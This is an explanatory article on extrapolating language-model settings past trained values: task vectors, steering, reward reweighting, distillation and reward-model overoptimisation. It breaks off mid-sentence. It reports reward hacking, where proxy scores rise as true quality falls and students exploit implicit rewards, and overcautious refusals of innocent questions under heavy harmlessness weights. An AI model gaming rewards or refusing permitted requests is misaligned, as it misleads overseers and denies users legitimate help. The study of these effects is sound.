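# Evaluating model behaviour beyond the settings a model was trained at

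## What it means to push a model past its training

After a language model's main training, developers can change its behaviour by training it further on examples, training it to score well on a reward, adding a direction to its internal state while it runs, or blending its weights with those of a related model. Most of these methods have a number that sets how much of the change to apply, and the software allows values below zero or higher than any used in training. Extrapolation means using a setting outside the range that someone trained or tuned against data. It is appealing mostly because it can make a behaviour stronger or weaker with one multiplication instead of a new training run. The result may be a better model or gibberish, and nobody can tell which from the training data.

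### The model and the ways to change it

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A model amounts to a distribution over responses, which Lambert calls the policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Claims about the model's behaviour are therefore claims about how often something happens, and a single reply is weak evidence for or against such a claim.

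The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt while producing its output. As Braun (2025) describes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, each token becomes a vector, a stack of layers updates that vector using the surrounding tokens, and a last step turns it into probabilities. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in Braun's experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries.

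Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make such responses more probable. In preference training, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down.

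A reward model turns those picks into a score. In the common version, each response $i$ gets a number $r_i$, and the chance that a person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want.

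Training on the score alone is risky because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

KL divergence measures how far a new model's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the two models match. Suppose the starting model opens replies with "Sure" and "Certainly" equally often, and the new one opens with "Certainly" nine times in ten. The divergence for that choice is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

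A steering vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used version, in which a researcher runs the model on texts that show some trait and texts that lack it, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This difference is a direction $v$, which the researcher multiplies by a strength $\alpha$ and adds to the activations while the model generates text: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$.

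Task vectors apply a similar idea to a model's weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) computed a task vector by subtracting the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. Adding this vector to the starting model recovers the fine-tuned one, and adding some other multiple gives a model that no training run produced.

Model merging builds one model from several by adding or averaging their weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute its success mainly to the models having the same starting weights. Models fine-tuned from the same weights stay close together and keep the same internal layout, so averaging combines matching parts. Networks with different starting weights may hold the same feature in different places, and naively averaging them usually ruins both.

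### The coefficient scale

Take a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model to be more polite. One of its weights stood at 0.30 before the training and at 0.34 after it. The coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the change:

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

| Coefficient | That weight | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | starting model, before the politeness training |
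| 0.5 | 0.32 | interpolation, half the change |
| 1 | 0.34 | trained endpoint, the model that training produced |
| 2 | 0.38 | extrapolation, twice the change |

A coefficient of −1 would put the weight at 0.26 and might make the model ruder than it was to begin with. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale to compare training methods.

The weights can be extrapolated exactly, but the model's behaviour may not change in proportion to them. Suppose the starting model, at coefficient 0, thanks the customer in 20% of replies, and the trained model, at coefficient 1, does so in 60%. A straight line through these points predicts 100% at coefficient 2. The actual model might thank every customer once or several times. It might also start granting refunds it should refuse, if the polite replies in the training data also tended to be agreeable. A plot of measured behaviour against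 the coefficient is called a response curve, and it can change direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports mathematics scores that rose and then fell as the coefficient grew.

Training didn't produce the model at 0.5 either, since it moves the weights along a winding path that generally doesn't pass through the midpoint of the straight line between its two ends. Interpolation is still better supported than extrapolation. Evaluators can measure the models on both sides, and models with a common ancestor tend to have what Song and Zheng call linear mode connectivity, meaning that along the straight line from one to the other, the error on the training objective never rises much above that of the worse end. That property applies only between the two models, so it puts no limit on the error at coefficient 2.

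The same scale applies to rewards. A coefficient of 1 is the reward's weight in training, and 2 doubles that weight while the KL penalty stays the same. At 0, only the penalty remains, so the model does best by matching the starting model.

A steering strength of 1 does not correspond to a trained setting, because the steering vector is an average and training never fitted any multiple of it. To build a vector that represents impatience, Braun used questions such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model processed each question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Braun recorded the output of layer 13 at the answer token, subtracted the patient recording from the impatient one, and averaged the differences over 250 questions. Braun did not try out any strength during this procedure or check the resulting text against data.

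Strength 1 is a natural unit because it adds exactly one average gap, which would move the average patient activation onto the average impatient one. It is still a convention, since a vector half as long would need strength 2 to have the same effect. A steering vector has a fitted range only if somebody has measured behaviour at several strengths and chosen among them, and Lambert notes that the upper limit on useful strengths is not well established.

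### Three gaps in supervision

Supervision here means data that connect what a model does with what people want from it. It can be missing for quite different reasons.

The simplest case is setting a coefficient to a value that no training run used. Suppose the polite model grovels at coefficient 2. Training had no chance to correct this, because the model was never run at that value during training.

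A combination can also be new even when every coefficient in it is at its trained setting. Suppose the company fine-tunes a second copy of the starting model for brevity and then adds both task vectors at coefficient 1. No training run included both changes, and the combined model might reply with a brief, polite thank-you and no answer. Ilharco and colleagues measured how much accuracy image classifiers kept when task vectors were combined, using eight tasks. Models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately for each task, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. The loss is modest, but finding it took an experiment because it could not be calculated from the separate models' scores. Song and Zheng report that merged models do worse on all their tasks when the separate changes overlap and conflict, and that a full theory of which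 abilities survive is still elusive.

A model can also produce outputs unlike any that people labelled. The company's reward model learned from people's choices between replies of the kind that earlier models wrote. If the new model apologises four times in a paragraph, nobody has compared such a reply with a better one, so its score is a guess. The coefficient doesn't determine whether this happens. It can happen at coefficient 1 during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps writing new responses and the reward model scores them without human review. A model at coefficient 1.2 may still produce replies like the ones people compared, in which case the old labels are still relevant.

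### Testing without training data

Extrapolated models can be evaluated despite these gaps. They take prompts and return text like any other model, so anyone with the weights can run them and count how often they behave in a given way.

Ilharco and colleagues pushed a model past its training by giving a task vector a negative coefficient. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, and then subtracted the task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) from the starting model. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the toxic share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, so the model handled ordinary text almost as well as before. Although training had only moved the model towards toxicity, the measurements at a negative coefficient are just as valid. The researchers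 also used validation data to choose how much to subtract, which extended the fitted range to the chosen setting without further training.

The lack of training data also removes any reason to trust a setting, an input or a measure that nobody has tested. At coefficient 1, a developer can at least argue that training optimised this very model on similar data. That argument is weak for unusual prompts, and at coefficient 2 it doesn't apply at all. Good results at 1.5 don't show that the model works well at 2, and a model that handles routine complaints well may still mishandle a customer who threatens to sue. A politeness score that counts thank-yous may also keep rising while customers get more annoyed.

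Results from one model do not show how another will behave. Xu and colleagues pushed several models past coefficient 1 and tested them on mathematics, which they had been trained on, and on general abilities. General abilities stayed near their starting level when the change came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but declined faster when it came from supervised fine-tuning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) studied models that write code and found that a trade-off between correct and efficient programs continued past the trained interval, but that the stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 32 billion.

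A certificate is evidence for a claim with four parts: a behaviour, a setting, a population of inputs, and a bound on the error. For the polite model, the claim might be, with 95% confidence, that at coefficient 2 and with the standard instructions, at most 1% of replies to emails like last month's promise a refund that policy forbids. The claim has to state the population because the 1% could otherwise refer to easy emails only, and the setting because someone might otherwise quote the figure for coefficient 3.

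*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such claims and checking them on random samples of prompts. In one result, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen-3, a Chinese open-weight model, has, with 95% confidence, at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This claim has all four parts, but it gives a minimum failure rate, so a certificate can establish that a model is bad.

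*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) shows how strictly a guarantee is tied to one setting and one population. It certifies judges, models that classify another model's replies as safe or unsafe, by bounding how often the judge errs on replies from a fixed generator. The generator's weights, its method of picking tokens, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts must all stay the same. Any change that alters the distribution of replies voids the certificate, even if the judge is unchanged. Moving the generator from coefficient 1 to coefficient 2 is such a change, and so is adding a steering vector, which alters the replies but not the weights. To restore the certificate, the company would have to collect replies from the model at its new setting, label them, and compute the bound again.

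## Raising the weight on a reward after training

A developer who suspects that a reward should have counted for more can retrain the model with a heavier weight on it, but this is slow and expensive. The usual training objective has an exact solution, and if training reached it, the starting and trained models together determine the model that any other reward weight would have produced. Computing that model requires neither the reward nor another training run. The algebra is as valid for doubling the weight (λ = 2) as for halving it (λ = 0.5), but it doesn't guarantee that people would like the model at λ = 2.

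### From the objective to the formula

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. To get the best model for a prompt $x$, take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

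To see that nothing beats this, solve the equation for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For any model π, the objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same whatever π is. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π matches π*.

Now multiply the reward by λ. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $(e^{r/\beta})^\lambda$, and the solution above gives $e^{r/\beta} = Z(x)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}/\pi_{\text{start}}$. The $Z(x)^\lambda$ is the same for every response, so it disappears in the rescaling:

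$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the starting model, and λ = 1 gives the trained one. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so λ = 2 after training with β = 0.1 corresponds to training with β = 0.05.

The derivation assumes that training found the exact optimum, but real training searches only the distributions that the network can represent, and it stops when the budget runs out. The formula can also be read without this assumption. For any two models, $\log(\pi_{\text{trained}}/\pi_{\text{start}})$ is itself a reward, called the implicit reward, and the trained model is exactly optimal for it at β = 1. Raising λ always puts more weight on the implicit reward, but it puts more weight on the developer's chosen reward only to the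 extent that the two agree. If politeness training also made the customer-service model more likely to grant refunds, the implicit reward includes that tendency too.

### Why the largest ratio wins

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and only three replies are possible. Reply A is correct but curt. Reply B is correct and polite. Reply C is polite but promises a refund that policy forbids.

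| Reply | Start | Trained | Ratio | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 10.4% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| B, good | 39.9% | 69% | 1.73 | 82.7% | 65.7% | 26.2% |
| C, rare flaw | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 6.9% | 31.9% | 73.5% |

For λ = 2, the formula multiplies each starting probability by the square of its ratio. That gives 0.60 × 0.5² = 0.15 for A, about 1.19 for B and 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.44, gives the percentages in the table.

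At λ = 2 the result looks like a success because B has risen from 69% to 83%, but C overtakes B at about λ = 3.4. B's lead is about 400 to 1 at λ = 0, and each unit of λ multiplies C's weight by 10 and B's by only 1.73, so the lead shrinks by a factor of about 5.8 per unit. Rarity gives surprisingly little protection, since even if C were a thousand times rarer in both models, with the same ratio between them, it would overtake B at about λ = 7.3.

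A response's share grows with λ as long as its log ratio is above the average log ratio of the responses the model gives at that λ. Raising λ removes low-ratio responses, which raises the average, until only the response with the largest ratio is still above it. B's share peaks just past λ = 2 and then falls, even though training had made B more probable. The average implicit reward, which the method is maximising, climbs from 0.19 at λ = 1 to 0.54, 1.08 and 1.83 at λ = 2, 3 and 4. It can never fall as λ rises, because its slope is the variance of the log ratio, so it doesn't show when B's share starts to fall.

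C's ratio could be large because the reward model overrates forbidden refunds, or largely by accident, because training does not control very small probabilities precisely. If the trained model had given C 0.3% and B 69.7%, few people would notice the difference at λ = 1, but at λ = 4 C would have about 2% instead of 73.5%. A forecast that reweights samples from the trained model therefore depends heavily on the few Cs that happen to be sampled.

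### Mixing two models token by token

The formula applies to whole responses, and rescaling it means summing over every response that the model could write, which is impossible in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, applied it to one token at a time instead. At each step, both models read the text so far and produce logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The software mixes the two sets of logits and draws the next token from the result:

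$$\text{next token} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{start}}\big).$$

At λ = 2, the combined logits are twice the trained model's logits minus the starting model's. Running two models doubles the time and memory, but changing λ takes no extra compute.

Rescaling at every token is only an approximation because it doesn't account for the responses each token leads to. Suppose both models open half their replies with "Sorry" and half with "Hello". After "Sorry", the starting model offers a remedy 10% of the time and the trained model 50% of the time. After "Hello", they behave identically. At λ = 2, the token rule leaves the openings at 50% each, since training didn't change them. The exact formula, which rescales whole responses, raises "Sorry" to 74% because that opening leads to the responses that training favoured. Replies that open with "Sorry"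 and offer a remedy make up 45% under the token rule and 66% under the exact formula.

In general, the exact formula multiplies the weight of each opening by a further factor, the average of $(\pi_{\text{trained}}/\pi_{\text{start}})^\lambda$ over the starting model's continuations. This factor is 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the token rule is exact at both values. Between them, the factor is at most 1. Past λ = 1, it is at least 1 and has no upper limit, so the token rule's error can become much larger.

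To check the approximation, one can retrain a model at the reward weight that λ imitates and compare it with the mixed model. Liu and colleagues first did this with a small summarising model and an artificial reward for any summary between 40 and 50 tokens long. As λ rose, the mixed and retrained models received similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. With Google's larger PaLM 2 model as judge, both models' summaries beat the starting model's less and less often, as expected from a reward that ignored content. The approximation worked well here, reproducing the loss of quality that retraining caused.

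Their next test used a reward model fitted to human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained with β = 0.1, tried λ = 2, 5 and 10 among other values, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of mixed and retrained models agreed well even at these values of λ. With both kinds of model, some values above 1 beat the originally trained model (λ = 1), which showed that the original training had put too little weight on the reward.

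A second measure in the same experiment was less favourable. It was how often a model gave the higher average log-probability per token to the summary people had preferred in a pair. The mixed and retrained models scored similarly at small λ but differed more as λ grew, and Liu and colleagues conclude in the appendix that the token rule fails as an approximation when λ is above 1. The two findings are compatible, since models can beat a common opponent equally often while writing quite different things. A matching win rate is therefore weak evidence that some other behaviour matches. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find promising settings and then retraining at those, which seems sensible.

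In one example from each of two models, fluency also suffered at high settings. At λ = 0, Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, gave instructions for making a fake credit card. At λ = 1 it warned against making one, and at λ = 10 it still did, but with misspelled words that ran together. PaLM 2 had to restate arguments about student debt without adding any of its own. It invented points at λ near 0, stayed faithful at λ = 2, and at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word with stray characters between them.

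A headline score can improve while other abilities get worse. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained one added layer on preference data, ran the model with and without it, and mixed the logits by the same rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 2 raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 45.1% to 50.3%, but the model's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. When they doubled the earlier fine-tuning on multi-turn dialogue, the score fell much less, from 7.39 to 7.06.

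Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differ between models in a way that matters for anyone hoping to predict trouble:

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 57.01 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 60.05 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 60.65 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 57.92 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 54.74 |

Qwen's decline began well inside the range between the two models, so measurements at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 would have predicted more of it than of Llama's. Llama's score rose until λ = 1 and then fell below its starting value. Its rise slowed between 0.5 and 1, which is at most a weak sign of the later fall.

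With image generators, raising the weight too far can leave no valid distribution to sample from. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) mixes diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and the mixture's variance satisfies $1/\sigma^2 = (1-\lambda)/\sigma_{\text{start}}^2 + \lambda/\sigma_{\text{trained}}^2$. If the trained model's variance were twice the starting model's, the right-hand side would be zero at λ = 2, which no normal distribution can satisfy. The paper's theorem therefore covers only λ between 0 and 1. In its sample images, quality improved up to λ = 1 and degraded beyond it. For text, the token rule gives valid probabilities at any λ, so the software never fails in a way that would alert the user.

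### Training a student past its teacher

Distillation can put the effect of a higher λ into a single model. In on-policy distillation, one model (the student) writes responses, and another (the teacher) assigns a probability to each token in them. Training then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is reward training in another form. Adding and subtracting the starting model's log-probability turns the objective into

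$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

which is the implicit reward with a weight of 1. They then multiplied the reward term by λ. The optimum is the formula derived above, with the teacher as the trained endpoint.

A student distilled at λ = 1.25 was trained at that setting, unlike a model mixed at decoding time, but its supervision is still extrapolated. The training signal comes entirely from the probabilities of models that already existed, not from the right-or-wrong checks used to train the teacher. The method also takes the same kind of shortcut as the token rule, because each token's update uses only the log ratio at that token and ignores the token's effect on later ones.

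The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode off. Yang and colleagues trained two teachers from it by reinforcement learning, one on 57,000 hard mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, or for code that passed every test, and 0 otherwise. They then distilled each teacher back into the starting model at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. They evaluated the students on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem, and on three coding benchmarks, with four.

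As λ increased from 0 to 1, accuracy and response length both rose steadily. At λ = 1 the student roughly matched its teacher, and at 1.25 it did better. At 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could drop. The smooth rise up to 1 gave no sign that these problems could appear by 1.5.

The table gives average accuracy at the main settings. It also includes a student distilled from both teachers at once, and ExPO, a method that extrapolates the model's weights directly, without further training.

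| Model | Maths, one teacher | Coding, one teacher | Maths, both teachers | Coding, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Distilled, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
| ExPO | 45.8 | 61.0 | 45.0 | 62.6 |

As Yang and colleagues emphasise, distillation at 1.25 was the only method to produce one student that beat both teachers on every benchmark. With two teachers, ExPO had a higher coding average, 62.6 against 62.0, and needed far less compute, but it did clearly worse on mathematics. Extrapolating the reward therefore looks more dependable than extrapolating the weights, though not better at everything.

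The paper explains the trouble at λ = 1.5 as the student exploiting the implicit reward. Some tokens have very large log ratios because of bias in the models rather than because they help solve the problem, and a heavier weight drives the student towards them. This is reply C at the level of tokens. Responses also kept getting longer past λ = 1, which the paper tentatively attributes to a known bias of implicit rewards towards length. Both explanations are plausible, but they remain conjectures because no experiment in the paper isolates the tokens with inflated ratios or holds length fixed.

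To test whether λ = 1.25 merely made up for undertraining the teacher, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher 100 more steps of reinforcement learning. Its average rose from 46.0 to 46.9, short of the 48.0 that the student reached after 50 steps of distillation. But in an appendix, with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's gain over the teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 in mathematics, while in coding it was 1.2 points. At least in mathematics, much of the benefit seems to be a substitute for longer training that takes less compute. The 0.3-point difference could also easily be noise, as the paper gives no error bars.

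The choice of 1.25 also needs some care, because Yang and colleagues picked it after seeing results on the same benchmarks on which they report the gains, and they tried only one other value above 1. A separate group, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), has since provided a better test in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*. They used λ = 1.25 without tuning it, on different training problems and six mathematics benchmarks. This setting beat ordinary distillation by between 1.3 and 4.3 points in four of five teacher–student pairs. In the fifth, it scored 44.4%, against 50.7% for ordinary distillation.

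In the four successes, the teachers and students all came from the Qwen3 family. In the failure, the teacher, MiMo-7B-RL, came from a different family. The reference in the ratio was the student's own starting model, from which MiMo was never trained, so the log ratio contained every difference between two unrelated models as well as what reinforcement learning had taught MiMo. A single failing pair can't establish the cause, but Yang and colleagues have other evidence that supports this explanation. When they distilled a 4-billion-weight teacher into a 1.7-billion-weight student, results improved if the ratio used the teacher's own starting model as its reference. This requires access to the teacher's starting model, which developers often lack.

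Fang and colleagues also compared a Qwen3 teacher's log-probability for each token with the student's, using 8,192 responses to mathematics questions. The average gap was 1.23 for words and symbols that affect style, such as "let's", "finally" and formatting marks, and 0.35 for mathematical content. Because λ multiplies this gap, raising λ from 1 to 1.25 changes the reward for a style token 3.5 times as much, on average, as the reward for a mathematical token. Responses were also longer at the higher weight, averaging 5,250 tokens at λ = 1.25 and 4,730 at λ = 1 over the last 20 rounds of one comparison.

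One of their side experiments suggests what happens with no upper limit on λ. They trained a student only on its own log ratio to the pretrained model it came from, recomputing the ratio every round. Each round favoured tokens whose log ratio was above the current average, the same tokens whose share grows with λ. By the end, nearly every response was six tokens long, and none of 10,560 test responses was correct. When the updates applied only where a teacher's preference pointed the same way, the same student averaged 52.6%. This independent check on direction prevented the collapse, even though the student's own ratio still set the strength of each update.

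Neither distillation paper measured any safety behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, and Fang and colleagues tested only mathematics. It is therefore unknown whether students at λ = 1.25 refuse harmful requests, make false claims or cheat on tests more or less often than their teachers. This is worth testing because the Qwen3-4B teachers were trained with a KL penalty of zero, so no penalty discouraged their other behaviour from drifting away from the starting model's. Any such drift is part of the implicit reward, and λ = 1.25 amplifies it along with the changes in mathematical behaviour.

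### Several rewards at once

Developers often want to balance several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They usually give each reward a weight of zero or more and make the weights add up to 1. The permitted combinations of weights form a simplex, which is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two rewards and a triangle for three.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the λ formula to this case. If training on reward $i$ alone produces the model $\pi_i$, then the optimum for weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ is

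$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\sum_i \lambda_i} \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}.$$

On the simplex, the weights sum to 1, so the starting model drops out and the result is a weighted geometric mean of the trained models. But the formula is defined for any real weights, and they can leave the simplex in two ways. A weight can be negative, as in (1.5, −0.5), which rewards the model for doing badly on the second reward. The weights can also sum to more than 1, as in (1, 1), even though each reward has the same weight there as it had in training.

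When the rewards share a flaw, its effects then multiply, even if each is tolerable on its own. Suppose the starting model replies with a bare thank-you and no answer 1% of the time, and that politeness training and brevity training each raise this to 4%. At (0.5, 0.5), the reply's weight before rescaling is 0.04. At (1, 1), it is 0.01 × 4 × 4 = 0.16.

Staying on the simplex doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) studied single models that take the weights as part of the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The usual way to train such a model is to draw weights at random and maximise the average result. They prove that this can sacrifice performance in a hard region of the simplex. Suppose 10% of the draws fall in the hard region, and a change to the model gains one point everywhere else but loses one point there.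 The average rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training accepts the change, even though it leaves users in the hard region a point worse off.

Their remedy is to train more often on the reward weights that the current model serves worst. They compared it with several existing methods on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests, using 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. The score at the worst-served pair was 0.76 with their method, 0.41 with the best alternative, and 0.32 with an earlier method that trains one model on a fixed distribution of weights. On a summarising task, where the two rewards conflicted little, their method had no such advantage.

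A developer also could not easily guess in advance which part of the range would be hard. Lee and colleagues also trained their model with three fixed ways of drawing the weights. Drawing mostly from the middle of the range was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness. Parts of a range can therefore get little useful training even when the whole range counts as trained, and an average score over the whole range would hide this.

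The same experiments revealed a flaw in the harmlessness reward. On a dataset of ordinary assistant requests, models with a heavy harmlessness weight, still within the simplex, refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. According to the λ formula, raising the harmlessness weight above 1 would make such refusals even more common wherever training had raised their probability by more than that of the alternatives.

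Neither paper tested weights outside the simplex. Liu and colleagues give the general formula without an experiment, and Lee and colleagues define, train and evaluate their models only on the simplex. One of their baselines, Bone Soups, merges several trained models and has an extrapolation step. Lee and colleagues left that step out because the published code tunes it on validation data that overlap with the training data, which would have made the comparison unfair.

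## Optimising too hard against a reward model

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those that people compared to produce its training data, but optimising against its scores changes which responses the language model writes. Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that strong optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs that this data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, can then keep rising while the gold reward, a score that stands for what people want, falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

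Here, the amount of optimisation is the setting that goes out of range. It is usually measured by the KL divergence from the starting model. Raising λ after training increases the amount of optimisation, as does training for longer, weakening the KL penalty, or choosing from more samples.

### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, and the divergence from the starting model depends only on n:

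$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0 for n = 1, 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Suppose that in the customer-service comparisons, longer replies were usually better because they answered more of the customer's questions. The reward model may learn to score longer replies higher. Choosing the highest-scoring of four replies will then tend to help. But among 10,000 replies, some will be longer than any that people compared, and the highest-scoring one may repeat itself for three pages.

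To find the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality at every level of optimisation, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs written by a smaller language model. They held back 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores are in standard deviations, with the starting model's average at 0.

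One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million weights ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it ranked a confused sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

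### Two laws for the gold score

Writing $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found these formulas for the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve and are unrelated to steering strength or the weight of a KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes further optimisation more harmful to it.

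The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The score then falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

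The table uses invented constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| Distance d | KL, nats | n needed | Gold, best-of-n | Gold, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and going from 147 samples, at the peak, to 22,000 loses a quarter of the gain. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.08. This peak is harder to locate from early data because it depends exponentially on α/β. Overestimating that ratio by 10% moves the predicted peak from 4 to 4.8 nats for best-of-n, but from 20 to 33 nats for reinforcement learning.

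The fitted constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, and β fell as the proxies grew. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better proxy, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

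It isn't obvious why the gold score should fall at all, rather than level off. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings only

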